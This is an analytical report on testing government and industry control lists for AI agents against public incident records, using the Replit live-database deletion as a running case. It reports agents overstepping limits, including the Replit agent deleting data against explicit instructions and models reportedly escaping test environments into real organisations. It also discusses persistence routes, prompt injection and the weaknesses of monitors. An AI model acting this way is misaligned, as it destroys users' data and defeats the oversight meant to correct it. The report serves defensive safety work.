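# Testing Control Lists for AI Agents Against Records of Real Failures

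## What it means to test a control list against incidents

AI agents are programs that act for a user on computer systems, for example by running commands, editing files, sending mail or making payments. Governments and industry bodies publish lists of the safeguards, or controls, that organisations should put around them. There is now also a growing public record of agent failures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted 63 incidents that met its criteria in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Testing a control list against that record means asking, for each failure, whether the listed controls would have prevented it.

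In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the running system, as Fortune (2025) reported. Testing a control list against this incident means asking which of its items would have stopped the deletion. Withholding the database password from the agent might have stopped it, as might requiring a person to approve the command. The user had already told the agent many times not to change anything without permission, so at least one plausible safeguard was in place when the agent deleted the data.

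### Agents, controls and incidents

In an agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a command line, a browser or a mailbox. The model writes a request, ordinary code runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or something else stops the loop.

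What an agent can do depends on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that a caller may act. A database checks the credential and then executes the command, even if the command is a mistaken deletion. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access, meaning access to more tools than the task needs, among the conditions that lead to incidents. It also cites an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

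A control is a safeguard meant to prevent, limit, detect or undo harm. This definition is slightly wider than the usual one in computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has an entry for *security control* that covers safeguards for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but an agent can also cause other kinds of harm, such as sending money to the wrong person. A control list is a published set of controls for agents, whether its publisher calls it a checklist, a framework, guidance or a standard, and an item is one control as the list words it. One example of a control list is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

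An incident is a reported event in which an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Sources define the term differently. The OECD, whose definitions Ezell and colleagues quote, uses "incident" for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that plausibly could. Wang and colleagues also count attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on the market. Of their 199 incidents, 89 are such demonstrations and 72 caused harm in actual use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records, marks harm as realised only where a real party suffered a consequence. Anyone who scores a control list needs to know which kinds of event the records include, because a control that stops a researcher's demonstration may not have prevented any actual loss.

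The Replit deletion was both realised harm and a no-attacker failure, since nobody tried to mislead or misuse the agent. The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

Some reports wrongly attribute a failure to an AI agent. One headline said an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues found that case while checking 253 incident records against their most detailed sources, and they corrected 76 of the records. The most useful source is usually a postmortem, an account of an incident's causes that those involved, or investigators, write afterwards. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large systems, says a postmortem should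 cover the impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence. News stories usually report the outcome but not the mechanism.

### Four questions inside one

The question "Would the list have prevented this?" combines four questions, and a "no" to each one calls for a repair in a different place. For example, a company's agent might delete its customer records.

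Testing a control list against an incident includes checking whether the list has a relevant item, meaning one whose safeguard would have stopped some step that led to the harm. Suppose an agent ran a routine test that wiped a company's records because the test site and live site shared a database. If the list covers attackers at length but has no item on separating the two sites, the company can follow every item and still lose its data. Only the list's authors can fix that gap, by writing a new item.

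One question is whether the item applied to the organisation and system in the incident, since lists are written for particular readers. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends mandatory human approval at decision points, but in a section labelled as most relevant to developers of agents. Companies that only operate an agent "may want to reference" the section when they choose a product. An operator could read the guidance carefully and conclude that approval was the developer's job, and the wording would support that conclusion. Fixing this would require assigning the item to whoever can carry it out, or widening its scope, rather than adding more text about approval.

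A listed control may not have been in place when the incident happened. The company may have known about it, accepted that it applied, and never implemented it. Rewriting the list would not fix this. An audit, a budget, a legal duty, or a product that ships with the safeguard already on would help.

Testing a control against an incident includes asking whether the control would have worked. In the Replit code freeze, it did not. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules, and Replit's customer had given one, but it was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the system enforced it. The fix is to use a stronger mechanism, such as a credential that cannot delete anything, and to reword the item on the control list so that an instruction alone no longer satisfies it.

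Auditors make similar distinctions. *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes three kinds of fault. A deficiency in design means that the control is missing, or could not meet its aim even if it ran as designed. A deficiency in implementation means that a sound control was never put in place correctly. GAO's example is an agency that fails to tell its own organisations about its cost-estimating policy. A deficiency in operation means that the control does not run as designed, for instance because the agency has no trained staff. GAO adds that a control cannot operate effectively if its design or implementation was faulty, so the order of checking for these faults matters. The scheme needs two changes to work for control lists. It should separate missing items from weak ones, because different people fix them.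 It also needs a separate question about scope, because a published list goes out to thousands of organisations that its writers have never seen.

### Six prevention verdicts

A prevention verdict is the judgement on one item and one incident. It takes one of six values.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example: an agent deletes a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Would have prevented it | With the control, the harm would very probably not have occurred | The agent holds no credential for live data |
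| Would have reduced the harm | The harm would still have occurred, but on a smaller scale | A backup restores all but the last hour of records |
| Would only have detected it | The control would have revealed the harm without shrinking it | A log shows which command ran, and when |
| Was in place and failed | The control was meant to stop this harm, was active, and did not stop it | The agent breaks a standing rule against changes |
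| Irrelevant | The control touches no step that led to the harm | A filter looks for hidden instructions, and there were none |
| Cannot be judged | The record leaves out a fact on which the answer depends | No source says whether anybody approved the command |

A careful study records both the verdict, which describes the control's effect, and the answers to the four questions, which show where the fault lies. The fault lies with the company if a control would have prevented the incident but nobody had installed it, and with the list if every control on it was irrelevant.

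Two honest assessors can also disagree about an item simply because they define the harm differently, so they should name the harm before judging. Replit's customer eventually recovered the data. If the harm is the deletion, a backup reduced it, but if the harm is permanent loss, a backup prevented it and there may be no incident left to score.

### A claim about something that did not happen

"Was in place and failed" records a fact, while "would have prevented it" describes a hypothetical world in which the company had the control. Safety engineers call this second kind of claim counterfactual reasoning, and they have argued about it for years. *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety* (Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth, 2022) describes the traditional form as a "but-for" test, in which something counts as a cause if the accident would not have happened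 without it. US investigators reasoned this way when they tied the Asiana Flight 214 accident to a lack of pilot training. The test compares the actual world with a possible world that has the same background but one condition changed.

The hard part is working out what follows from that one change. If the agent's database password is taken away, the agent may find another one in a configuration file as it keeps trying to finish its task. The verdict then depends on what the agent would have done next. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues point out that a but-for statement requires a thorough understanding of the causal mechanism, and they conclude that investigators should estimate the probability of the other outcome instead of declaring it certain.

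Agents add a further source of chance, because the same model in the same situation does not always choose the same action. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit case offline, current models wiped the records in only about half of the runs that contained the reported hazard, a database shared with the live site. A single quiet rerun with a control switched on would therefore prove little. They write the effect of a hazard on harm as a difference between two probabilities:

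τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard, ¬H is its absence, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the condition. A control that removes the hazard and changes nothing else reduces the risk by that amount on average over many runs, but this average does not establish what would have happened in a particular incident.

Critics of but-for reasoning, cited by Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues, say it tempts investigators to reduce a tangled event to a single chain of causes, and to use the evidence to prove that somebody broke a procedure and then stop looking. The second temptation is strong for anyone who starts with a control list, since a long list will nearly always include something the organisation had not done. It is harder to show that the missing control would have changed the outcome, because that takes evidence about the mechanism, which public sources often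 lack. Ezell and colleagues note that incident reporting based on public data leaves out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not describe how controls performed. "Cannot be judged" should therefore be a common verdict, and readers should be suspicious of a study that never uses it.

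### The missing denominator

Incident records can't provide a control's success rate, even if the verdict on every known incident is correct. That rate is the number of times the control held divided by the number of times it was tested, and the records contain only failures. Nobody files a report when a manager refuses to approve a bad deletion, and nobody knows how many agents ran all year without trouble. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry samples public disclosures rather than agent runs, that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and that none of its counts estimates how well a control works.

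An invented example shows why it matters how many companies ran such agents. In one year, 28 companies report that an agent deleted live data. Of these, 18 required human approval for destructive commands and 10 did not. Approval was in place in 64% of the incidents, which looks bad for approval. The two hypothetical cases that follow add the number of companies that ran such agents.

| Invented figures | Companies running agents | Reported deletions | Share with a deletion |
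|---|---|---|---|
| World A, approval required | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| World A, no approval | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| World B, approval required | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| World B, no approval | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The 28 reports are identical in world A, where companies that require approval suffer deletions at a fifth of the rate of other companies, and in world B, where approval makes no difference.

The rates in World A also leave the verdict on any single incident uncertain. If the 100 companies without approval had required it, and had otherwise resembled the rest, about two of them would have lost data instead of ten. An investigator who marked all ten incidents "would have prevented it" would be right about roughly eight, but couldn't tell from the rates which eight. It is also generous to assume that the companies are otherwise alike. Companies that insist on approval probably also keep better backups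 and hire more careful engineers, and those habits may explain part of the gap between 2% and 10%.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent voluntary reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The FAA, the regulator that funds the system, cautions that these reports cover only a portion of the similar events that occur. It advises against using them to infer distributions or trends, but recommends them for spotting hazards. The same rule suits agent incidents. One well-documented case is enough to show that a control can fail in a certain way or that a list has a gap. But the rise from 63 incidents to 136 could have happened because agents became more dangerous, because there were more of them, or because more people wrote about their failures.

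Incident databases can show which kinds of failure recur. Case reports, from companies and from AI laboratories' own tests, can show how a single failure unfolded and which controls were in force. Other studies map many incidents onto controls, judging which controls are relevant to each. Experiments that rerun an incident with and without a control provide a comparison of outcomes that incident reports lack.

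## What the published control lists require

Governments have published three of the most detailed control lists for AI agents. Cyber-security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance in May 2026, and Singapore's technology regulator revised its framework in June. In October, three US agencies published ten practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. None of these lists is legally binding. They include many of the same safeguards but are meant for different organisations, and the October practices omit a type of attack that the other two cover at length.

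### Who the lists are for

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other agencies. One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance is intended for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its four main parts cover designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent. The design part is mainly for developers, the development part is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation parts are for vendors and operators.

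Each part groups unnumbered bullet points under short themes, such as identity management or isolation. There are 108 bullets: 14 on design, 34 on development, 23 on deployment and 37 on operation. An appendix adds 18 prerequisites from ordinary cyber security. Another 14 recommendations concern future risks. In one that bears directly on incident records, the agencies recommend that investigators use CAST, a method that looks for causes across a whole system, including its people and organisation, and not only in the part that broke.

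The guidance calls for human approval in its design part and, more firmly, in its operating part, where the agencies tell vendors and operators to "prevent agents from autonomously executing high-impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". Together, the two parts make both developers and operators responsible for this control. The guidance includes "deletion of critical records" among its examples of actions that need a checkpoint, so the item covers the Replit deletion.

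In the introduction to the guidance, the agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would never have given an agent access to a live customer database, and following it would have prevented almost any other serious incident too. The advice needs a separate score, because an assessor who counts it as an ordinary item will mark it "would have prevented it" nearly every time, and the list will look effective however little the other 108 items would have helped.

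Singapore's list is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's telecoms and media and promotes its technology industry. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 in June. The framework is for organisations in any sector that deploy agents. LatticeFlow, a company that assesses AI systems, keeps an online catalogue of such frameworks, which breaks this one down into 18 risks with a handful of controls under each.

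Sorting controls by risk helps anyone who starts from an incident. For example, the risk "Disruption to connected systems" is illustrated by the deletion of a production codebase. LatticeFlow lists five controls under it: ways to contain an agent and take it offline, limits on its activity while it runs, least-privilege access, gradual rollout, and a rule that denies an action when nobody is available to approve it. Human approval is instead listed under "Erroneous actions" and five other risks, and its text includes deletion among the irreversible actions that need a person's consent. Someone who looked up the Replit case only under "Disruption to connected systems" would wrongly conclude that Singapore's list had no approval item for it.

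The same arrangement inflates LatticeFlow's total of 94 controls, which counts a control once for each risk it applies to. The first 14 risks have 77 entries but only 42 different controls. The joint guidance also repeats controls, but has no codes to identify the repeats. Its design part, operating part and appendix all recommend keeping an agent's privileges to a minimum. The share of a list's items that are relevant to an incident therefore depends on whether a study merges these repeats.

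Singapore keeps updating its material on AI agents, so any assessment of its framework should give the version number. In October 2026 a minister told parliament that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A week later IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026).

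### The October 2026 practices for incidents with rogue agents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations. The US response was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Its full title refers to "super intelligence" (SI), which is now the US government's preferred term for AI, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The practices therefore concern systems that exist today.

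The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The Replit deletion qualifies because the agent broke an explicit rule and nobody had told it to delete anything. An agent that leaks files because of a prompt injection does not qualify, because the agencies specify in a footnote that injected commands count as instructions. They also use a footnote to distinguish control incidents, which originate in the AI system, from the usual "cybersecurity incident", which targets a computer system or its information. An agent can cause a control incident without any breach of computer security, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

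Many of these practices would score as irrelevant or incomplete against a record of prompt injections, but because of the definition's scope, not because the safeguards failed. The joint guidance, by contrast, focuses more on malicious people. It also discusses agents that misread a request or find a loophole in their goal, but three of its five worked scenarios start with a malicious person. In one, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

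The ten practices follow the stages of handling an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; mitigation and shutdown |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
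| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

Six of the ten controls apply only after something has gone wrong. Shutdown can reduce harm, and a report to the victim may let the victim limit it, but neither can prevent the event that triggered it. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that victims remain exposed despite these controls.

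Most of the preventive controls are in the first practice, which has ten numbered items. One is an allowlist for network access, enforced by software outside the agent that blocks connections to unlisted addresses and sends permitted traffic through a gateway that records it. Another is single-use infrastructure. The organisation sets up a machine for one run and then discards it, so an agent cannot leave notes or programs there for a later agent to find. A related item is to map the places where an agent could persist after its run, with particular attention to any channel through which it could copy its own model.

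The agencies also want organisations to build their security "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This assumption makes prevention verdicts stricter, because an assessor who follows the October practices should presume that an agent without the database password would have looked for another one.

Some of the recommendations conflict with what AI companies do now. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in the same month that almost complete reliance on AI monitors had become industry practice because tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also call for independent outside auditors, for policies on when to take a model or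 test offline, and for executives, once briefed on the risks, to decide whether to pause or restart a project.

It is less clear how far the practices apply to an ordinary company with a customer-service agent. The document is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it adds that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use super intelligence to adopt them. The document's narrower statement is the fairer basis for a verdict, so a shop whose agent refunds the wrong customer should not be counted as having ignored the practices.

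These boundaries may change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists future work on the institute's general incident-response guidelines, which the October practices draw on. It also lists work on who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers and users.

### Lists of risks, and other ways of sorting controls

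OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranking of security flaws in web applications, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its ten entries are risks, not controls, though companies often treat the list as a checklist. The risks include hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, abuse of its identity and privileges, poisoning of its memory, and agents that go rogue. Each entry also includes advice on prevention, which is the only part an assessor can score.

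Matching an incident to an OWASP entry classifies the failure but doesn't show that any of OWASP's recommendations would have stopped it. ASD's ACSC and its partners use OWASP's work only as a taxonomy for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attack on a system could unfold. A claim that OWASP's list "covers" every incident in a database should be taken to mean only that each incident fits one of the list's categories.

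Several other publishers list controls but organise them differently. GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, has an Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which traces risks to an agent's components, design and capabilities. LatticeFlow's catalogue lists 46 risks and 108 controls for it, though the 108 may include repeats, as the 94 for IMDA's framework does. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its Autonomy Levels and Control Framework in January 2026. The framework matches controls to how far an agent may act without a person, and the Alliance has itself tested it against incidents. The University of California, Berkeley, has a profile for agents that adapts NIST's general AI risk management framework and keeps its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage).

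These ways of sorting can lead to different controls for the same agent. Under a scheme based on autonomy, a coding assistant that asks before every command needs fewer safeguards than one that works alone overnight. Under a scheme based on capability, both need the same controls for running commands. The Replit user meant the agent to ask before acting, but it acted without asking. An assessor who assigned its controls by intended autonomy would have started from too low a level.

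NIST also proposed control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents in an August 2025 concept paper. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general security catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. The paper sets out the plan but has no finished items to score. Auditors can use AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, to certify a company's agent. A certificate is useful evidence for incident research because it records whether someone checked before the failure that a control was in place.

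### Ten common items

Ten safeguards recur often enough to be used for assessing incidents. The table compares them with the three government lists. "Required" means only that the wording is a plain directive. "Suggested" means that the text softens the item, for instance with "where possible", or mentions it only as background. The Singapore column quotes LatticeFlow's wording of the framework.

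| Item | ASD's ACSC | IMDA | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Required: "minimum required for its task" | Required: "only the minimum tools and data access" | Required: "what is necessary to perform intended tasks" |
| Approval before high-impact actions | Required: "prior human approval" | Required: "before high-stakes actions" | Absent from the technical controls |
| Separated environments | Suggested: isolation "where possible" | Required for high-risk tasks: "self-contained environments" | Suggested: "Where possible, use single-use infrastructure" |
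| Distrust of outside content | Required: "sanitisation for all agent inputs" | Required: "injection detection" | Absent from the technical controls; injected commands fall outside the incident definition |
| Vetted components | Required: "approved allow list of tools and versions" | Required: only "whitelisted" servers, sites and services | Suggested: "supply chain risk management" |
| Agent identity and inventory | Required: "Maintain a trusted registry" | Required: "unique, cryptographically verifiable identity" | Suggested: "asset and risk inventories" |
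| Testing before release | Required: "before production deployment" | Required: "Pre-deployment agent testing" | Required for the safeguards: "Test and red-team SI control measures" |
| Logging | Required: "Maintain comprehensive logs" | Required: records that "cannot be deleted" | Required: "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" |
| Monitoring with a way to stop the agent | Required: "live monitoring and interruption" | Required: "mechanisms to take agents offline" | Required: "block, contain, or terminate agent activity" |
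| Backup and rollback | Required for the agent's behaviour; absent for data | Suggested: "fallback solutions" | Suggested: "clean recovery baselines" |

Backup is the weakest of the ten. The joint guidance tells developers to build in "versioning and rollback mechanisms" to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", but restoring last week's version of an agent will not restore a customer table it deleted. The guidance also mentions reversibility after a task, without explaining how to achieve it. None of its 108 bullets plainly tells readers to keep copies of the data an agent can change in a place the agent can't reach. Organisations may well have such copies because general security standards require them, and the agencies want readers to apply those standards. But a company that followed only the agent guidance could end up without a backup.

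Assessors therefore need to split this item into rolling back the agent, which prevents the next failure, and restoring the data, which repairs the damage from the last one. A list can include either control without the other.

The lists' controls on separation mostly isolate an agent from other agents, from the network and from systems it does not need. The lists also tell developers to test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no lasting damage. The Replit case involved a different hazard, a database shared with the live site. An assessor should also check that a list's wording covers the boundary that failed before giving it credit for "separation".

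Testing has a similar gap. The October item is about testing the safeguards by having both people and AI systems attack them, whereas IMDA's is about testing whether the agent picks the right tools and uses them with the right inputs and in the right order. An agent can pass every competence test even if the mechanism meant to stop it has never run. LatticeFlow's version of the framework also includes a control that combines the two, in which testers have the agent attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work.

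All three lists also include a safeguard missing from the ten, which is to tell the agent what it may not do. The joint guidance has "do-not-do" rules, the October practices include instructions that identify "bounds, restrictions, or rules of engagement", and LatticeFlow's version of IMDA's framework has a control that prompts the agent to check its plan against its instructions. Since nothing enforces these limits, they should be left out of the yardstick, or at least not count as approval or least privilege.

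### Software, policy and instruction

The same item, such as approval before a deletion, can describe three different arrangements. A user may write "ask me first" in the agent's instructions, in which case the model usually asks but sometimes does not. A company may instead have a policy that an engineer must review destructive commands. That policy binds the engineer, but if the database executes commands as soon as they arrive, the review comes too late. In the strongest arrangement, software between the agent and the database recognises a deletion and holds it until a person has seen it and consented, so the deletion is blocked even if the model ignores its instructions.

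IMDA's framework, in LatticeFlow's version, makes this distinction most clearly. For higher-risk actions, it recommends "structural, rule-based safeguards over prompt-layer instructions", and it calls for authentication and authorisation to enforce least privilege. If the approval system itself fails, for example because the supervisor is unreachable, the action does not go ahead. Under the joint guidance, system designers or operators should decide when a person has to approve an action, and the agent should not. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the approval step by judging a deletion to be routine.

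Many items in the joint guidance are clearly of one type. Denying access to any agent missing from a registry is a software control, while assigning legal accountability and training staff are policy. Other items could be any of the three types. For example, the agencies call for "declarative safety contracts" with constraints that agents cannot override, but they don't specify how to enforce those constraints. A company could satisfy its own auditors with a strongly worded prompt and learn only from a failure that the agent could override it.

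Other items use one model to check another. The joint guidance includes a secondary agent that compares new tasks with policy before they run. This is stronger than an instruction to the first agent because software can enforce the secondary agent's refusal. But the secondary agent is still a model, and it may misread the situation or be deceived by the same hidden text. When such a check fails, an assessor should record whether the model misjudged the task or the software failed to act on its judgement.

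Singapore's financial regulator has proposed checks that work without a person at the moment of action, because agents can now act faster than people can practically oversee. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper that the regulator published in July with banks and technology firms. Before an agent's action goes through, a checkpoint verifies that it is within the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records the action. Firms have tried the framework in areas including payments, wealth management and client advice. Such a limit would stop an agent from paying out ten times its allowance, but not from paying a permitted amount to the wrong person.

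If an agent asks for approval two hundred times a day, the reviewer starts to approve requests without reading them. IMDA's framework treats this as a risk in itself. The remedies in LatticeFlow's version are short, readable requests, approval levels that match the stakes, and statistics on the reviewers, since very low refusal rates or very short response times may mean that they approve without looking. For incident research, a record that a human approved an action therefore does not establish whether the control was working. The record would also have to include what the person saw and how long they took, and few public accounts include this.

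### What is binding

The October practices are voluntary by their own description, and the joint guidance and Singapore's framework are recommendations, so ignoring them does not in itself break the law. A customer, insurer or regulator can still make a recommendation binding by writing it into a contract or licence. Assessors who ask why a control was missing should look for such documents, because they show whether the company was obliged to have it.

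The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers will have to build these systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. These duties were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

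Even then, the Act's requirements will only partly overlap with the ten items. The Act requires that a person be able to understand, override and halt the system, which is closer to monitoring with a way to stop the agent than to approval before each high-impact action. The high-risk class also depends on what a system is for, not on how much it can do alone, so it includes an agent that ranks job applicants but generally not a coding agent with the password to a company's live database.

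## What incident databases record about controls

Public databases of AI failures describe what went wrong and who was harmed, but contain little about the controls in place. Even the Agent Incident Registry, which specialises in agents, has no information on how controls performed for four out of five of its records. An assessor can still use these databases to find kinds of failure that a control list does not cover. They provide poor evidence that an item on the list works, largely because of how each database selects its records.

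### How an event becomes a record

People submit news articles, court filings or company statements to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether each one describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. For example, the database has 12 reports on Incident 1604, in which OpenAI models reportedly broke into the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, but counts them as one incident.

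*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This but-for test applies to the AI system, not its safeguards. The editor then writes a description of about 500 characters and records who built the system, who ran it, whom it harmed and what kind of system it was, but there is no field for controls.

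The database also accepts near harm, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. Similarly, if software blocks an agent's deletion command, the event would probably never enter the database. Cases where controls worked are therefore missing partly because nobody publicises them and partly because the rules exclude them.

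The OECD's monitor builds its records from news articles, and most of the process is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country, using three articles from prominent outlets. The monitor adds further articles for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. Few companies finish a postmortem in four days, so the record draws on coverage from the period when outsiders know least about the controls.

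For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and other incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records as of 5 September 2026. Each record needed a source they could open and a word-for-word quotation from it establishing the event. Another 52 leads failed this test and do not appear in the counts. One curator settled the labels, and a second person checked them all but could see the curator's choices, so the Registry has no measure of how often two people would agree independently.

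| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one record | A harmful or nearly harmful event | A cluster of news articles about an incident or hazard | An event, campaign, joint advisory or vulnerability |
| Main sources | News, court filings, company and regulator documents | News | Security advisories, researchers, vendors, courts, news |
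| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | A curator and a reviewer |
| Attacks that researchers only demonstrated | Usually left out | Possible, as hazards | Included |
| Fields on controls | None | None listed | Type of safeguard, whether something bypassed it, later fixes |

The AI Incident Database also hosts several optional classification schemes, some of which cover causes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The paper adds that finding the cause of an incident requires records of the safeguards and approval procedures in force at the time, which news reports seldom contain. A common reporting form could collect this information, but the 29 criteria drawn up for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal,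 2025) leave mitigations to possible later guidelines. Axios reported in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) that an industry coalition has proposed its own form.

### Realised harm in the Agent Incident Registry

The Registry sorts its records into four classes by how the event became public. Realised harm is common in two of the classes and almost absent from the other two.

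| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| No-attacker failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw, usually to its maker | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall figure of 38% depends mainly on the mix of classes. If researchers had disclosed another 100 flaws that harmed nobody, the figure would have dropped to 31%, although agents would have done the same damage. The mix also affects any test of a control list. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records, so an assessor who uses the whole Registry is mostly checking the list against attacks that hurt nobody. Demonstrations make up a smaller share of the catalogue that Wang and colleagues built for rerunning incidents, so the same list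 could score differently there.

Some records concern people who acted on an AI system's output, and 44 concern physical machines without generative AI. These are not about agents in the sense used here, so Kumar and colleagues single out 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. Failures without an attacker make up 38 of these 336 records (11%) but 34 of the 81 cases of realised harm (42%). A filter for injected instructions would not have helped in any of those 34 cases, whereas least privilege, approval or a backup might have. Weighting every record equally would therefore make defences against attackers look more important than they are when judged by realised harm.

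A few active publishers also strongly affect the numbers. One independent security-research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The general databases have other reporting biases. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to miss harm inside private organisations. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's data as a record of media coverage, in which attention to themes such as privacy or cyberattacks rises and falls. A type of failure may become rarer in such a database because controls improved or because the press lost interest in it.

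### OWASP's categories and the missing facts about controls

Kumar and colleagues also mapped the Registry to OWASP's ten risks for agents. All 451 records within the list's scope fit at least one category, and 350 fit more than one, for a total of 964 labels. The 36 records outside its scope are mostly failures of machines without generative AI.

This complete coverage is less impressive than it sounds because some categories are very broad. "Tool misuse" includes any unsafe use of a legitimate tool by an agent that stays within its privileges. "Rogue agents" includes harmful behaviour outside the agent's intended function or authorised scope. Together, these two categories can cover almost anything an agent does wrong on its own. The mapping is still useful as an index. For instance, someone revising an item about corrupted memory can look up the relevant cases and read their sources.

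The sources often lack the information needed to judge whether a control would have prevented a failure. Of the 487 records, 390 contain nothing on how controls performed, and the agent's access to tools is unknown in all of them. Information on the agent's authority and on whether its actions could be undone is too sparse to analyse. An assessor can't judge least privilege without knowing what the agent could reach and what its task required, or judge a backup without knowing whether anyone could restore the data. For most records, an assessor using the Registry alone would have to mark both items "cannot be judged".

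The remaining 97 records are unlikely to be a fair sample of how often controls succeed or fail. A researcher who defeats a filter will describe it, because defeating it is the finding, but a reporter who writes about a deleted database may never learn which safeguards the company had. A count of successes and failures in these records would probably include many defeated controls and few that held.

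Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their statistics because too few sources describe them. They also rule out claims about effectiveness, because the Registry lacks a denominator and has no similar agents with and without a given control to compare. Where a source does not mention a safeguard, they record "unknown" rather than assume it was missing.

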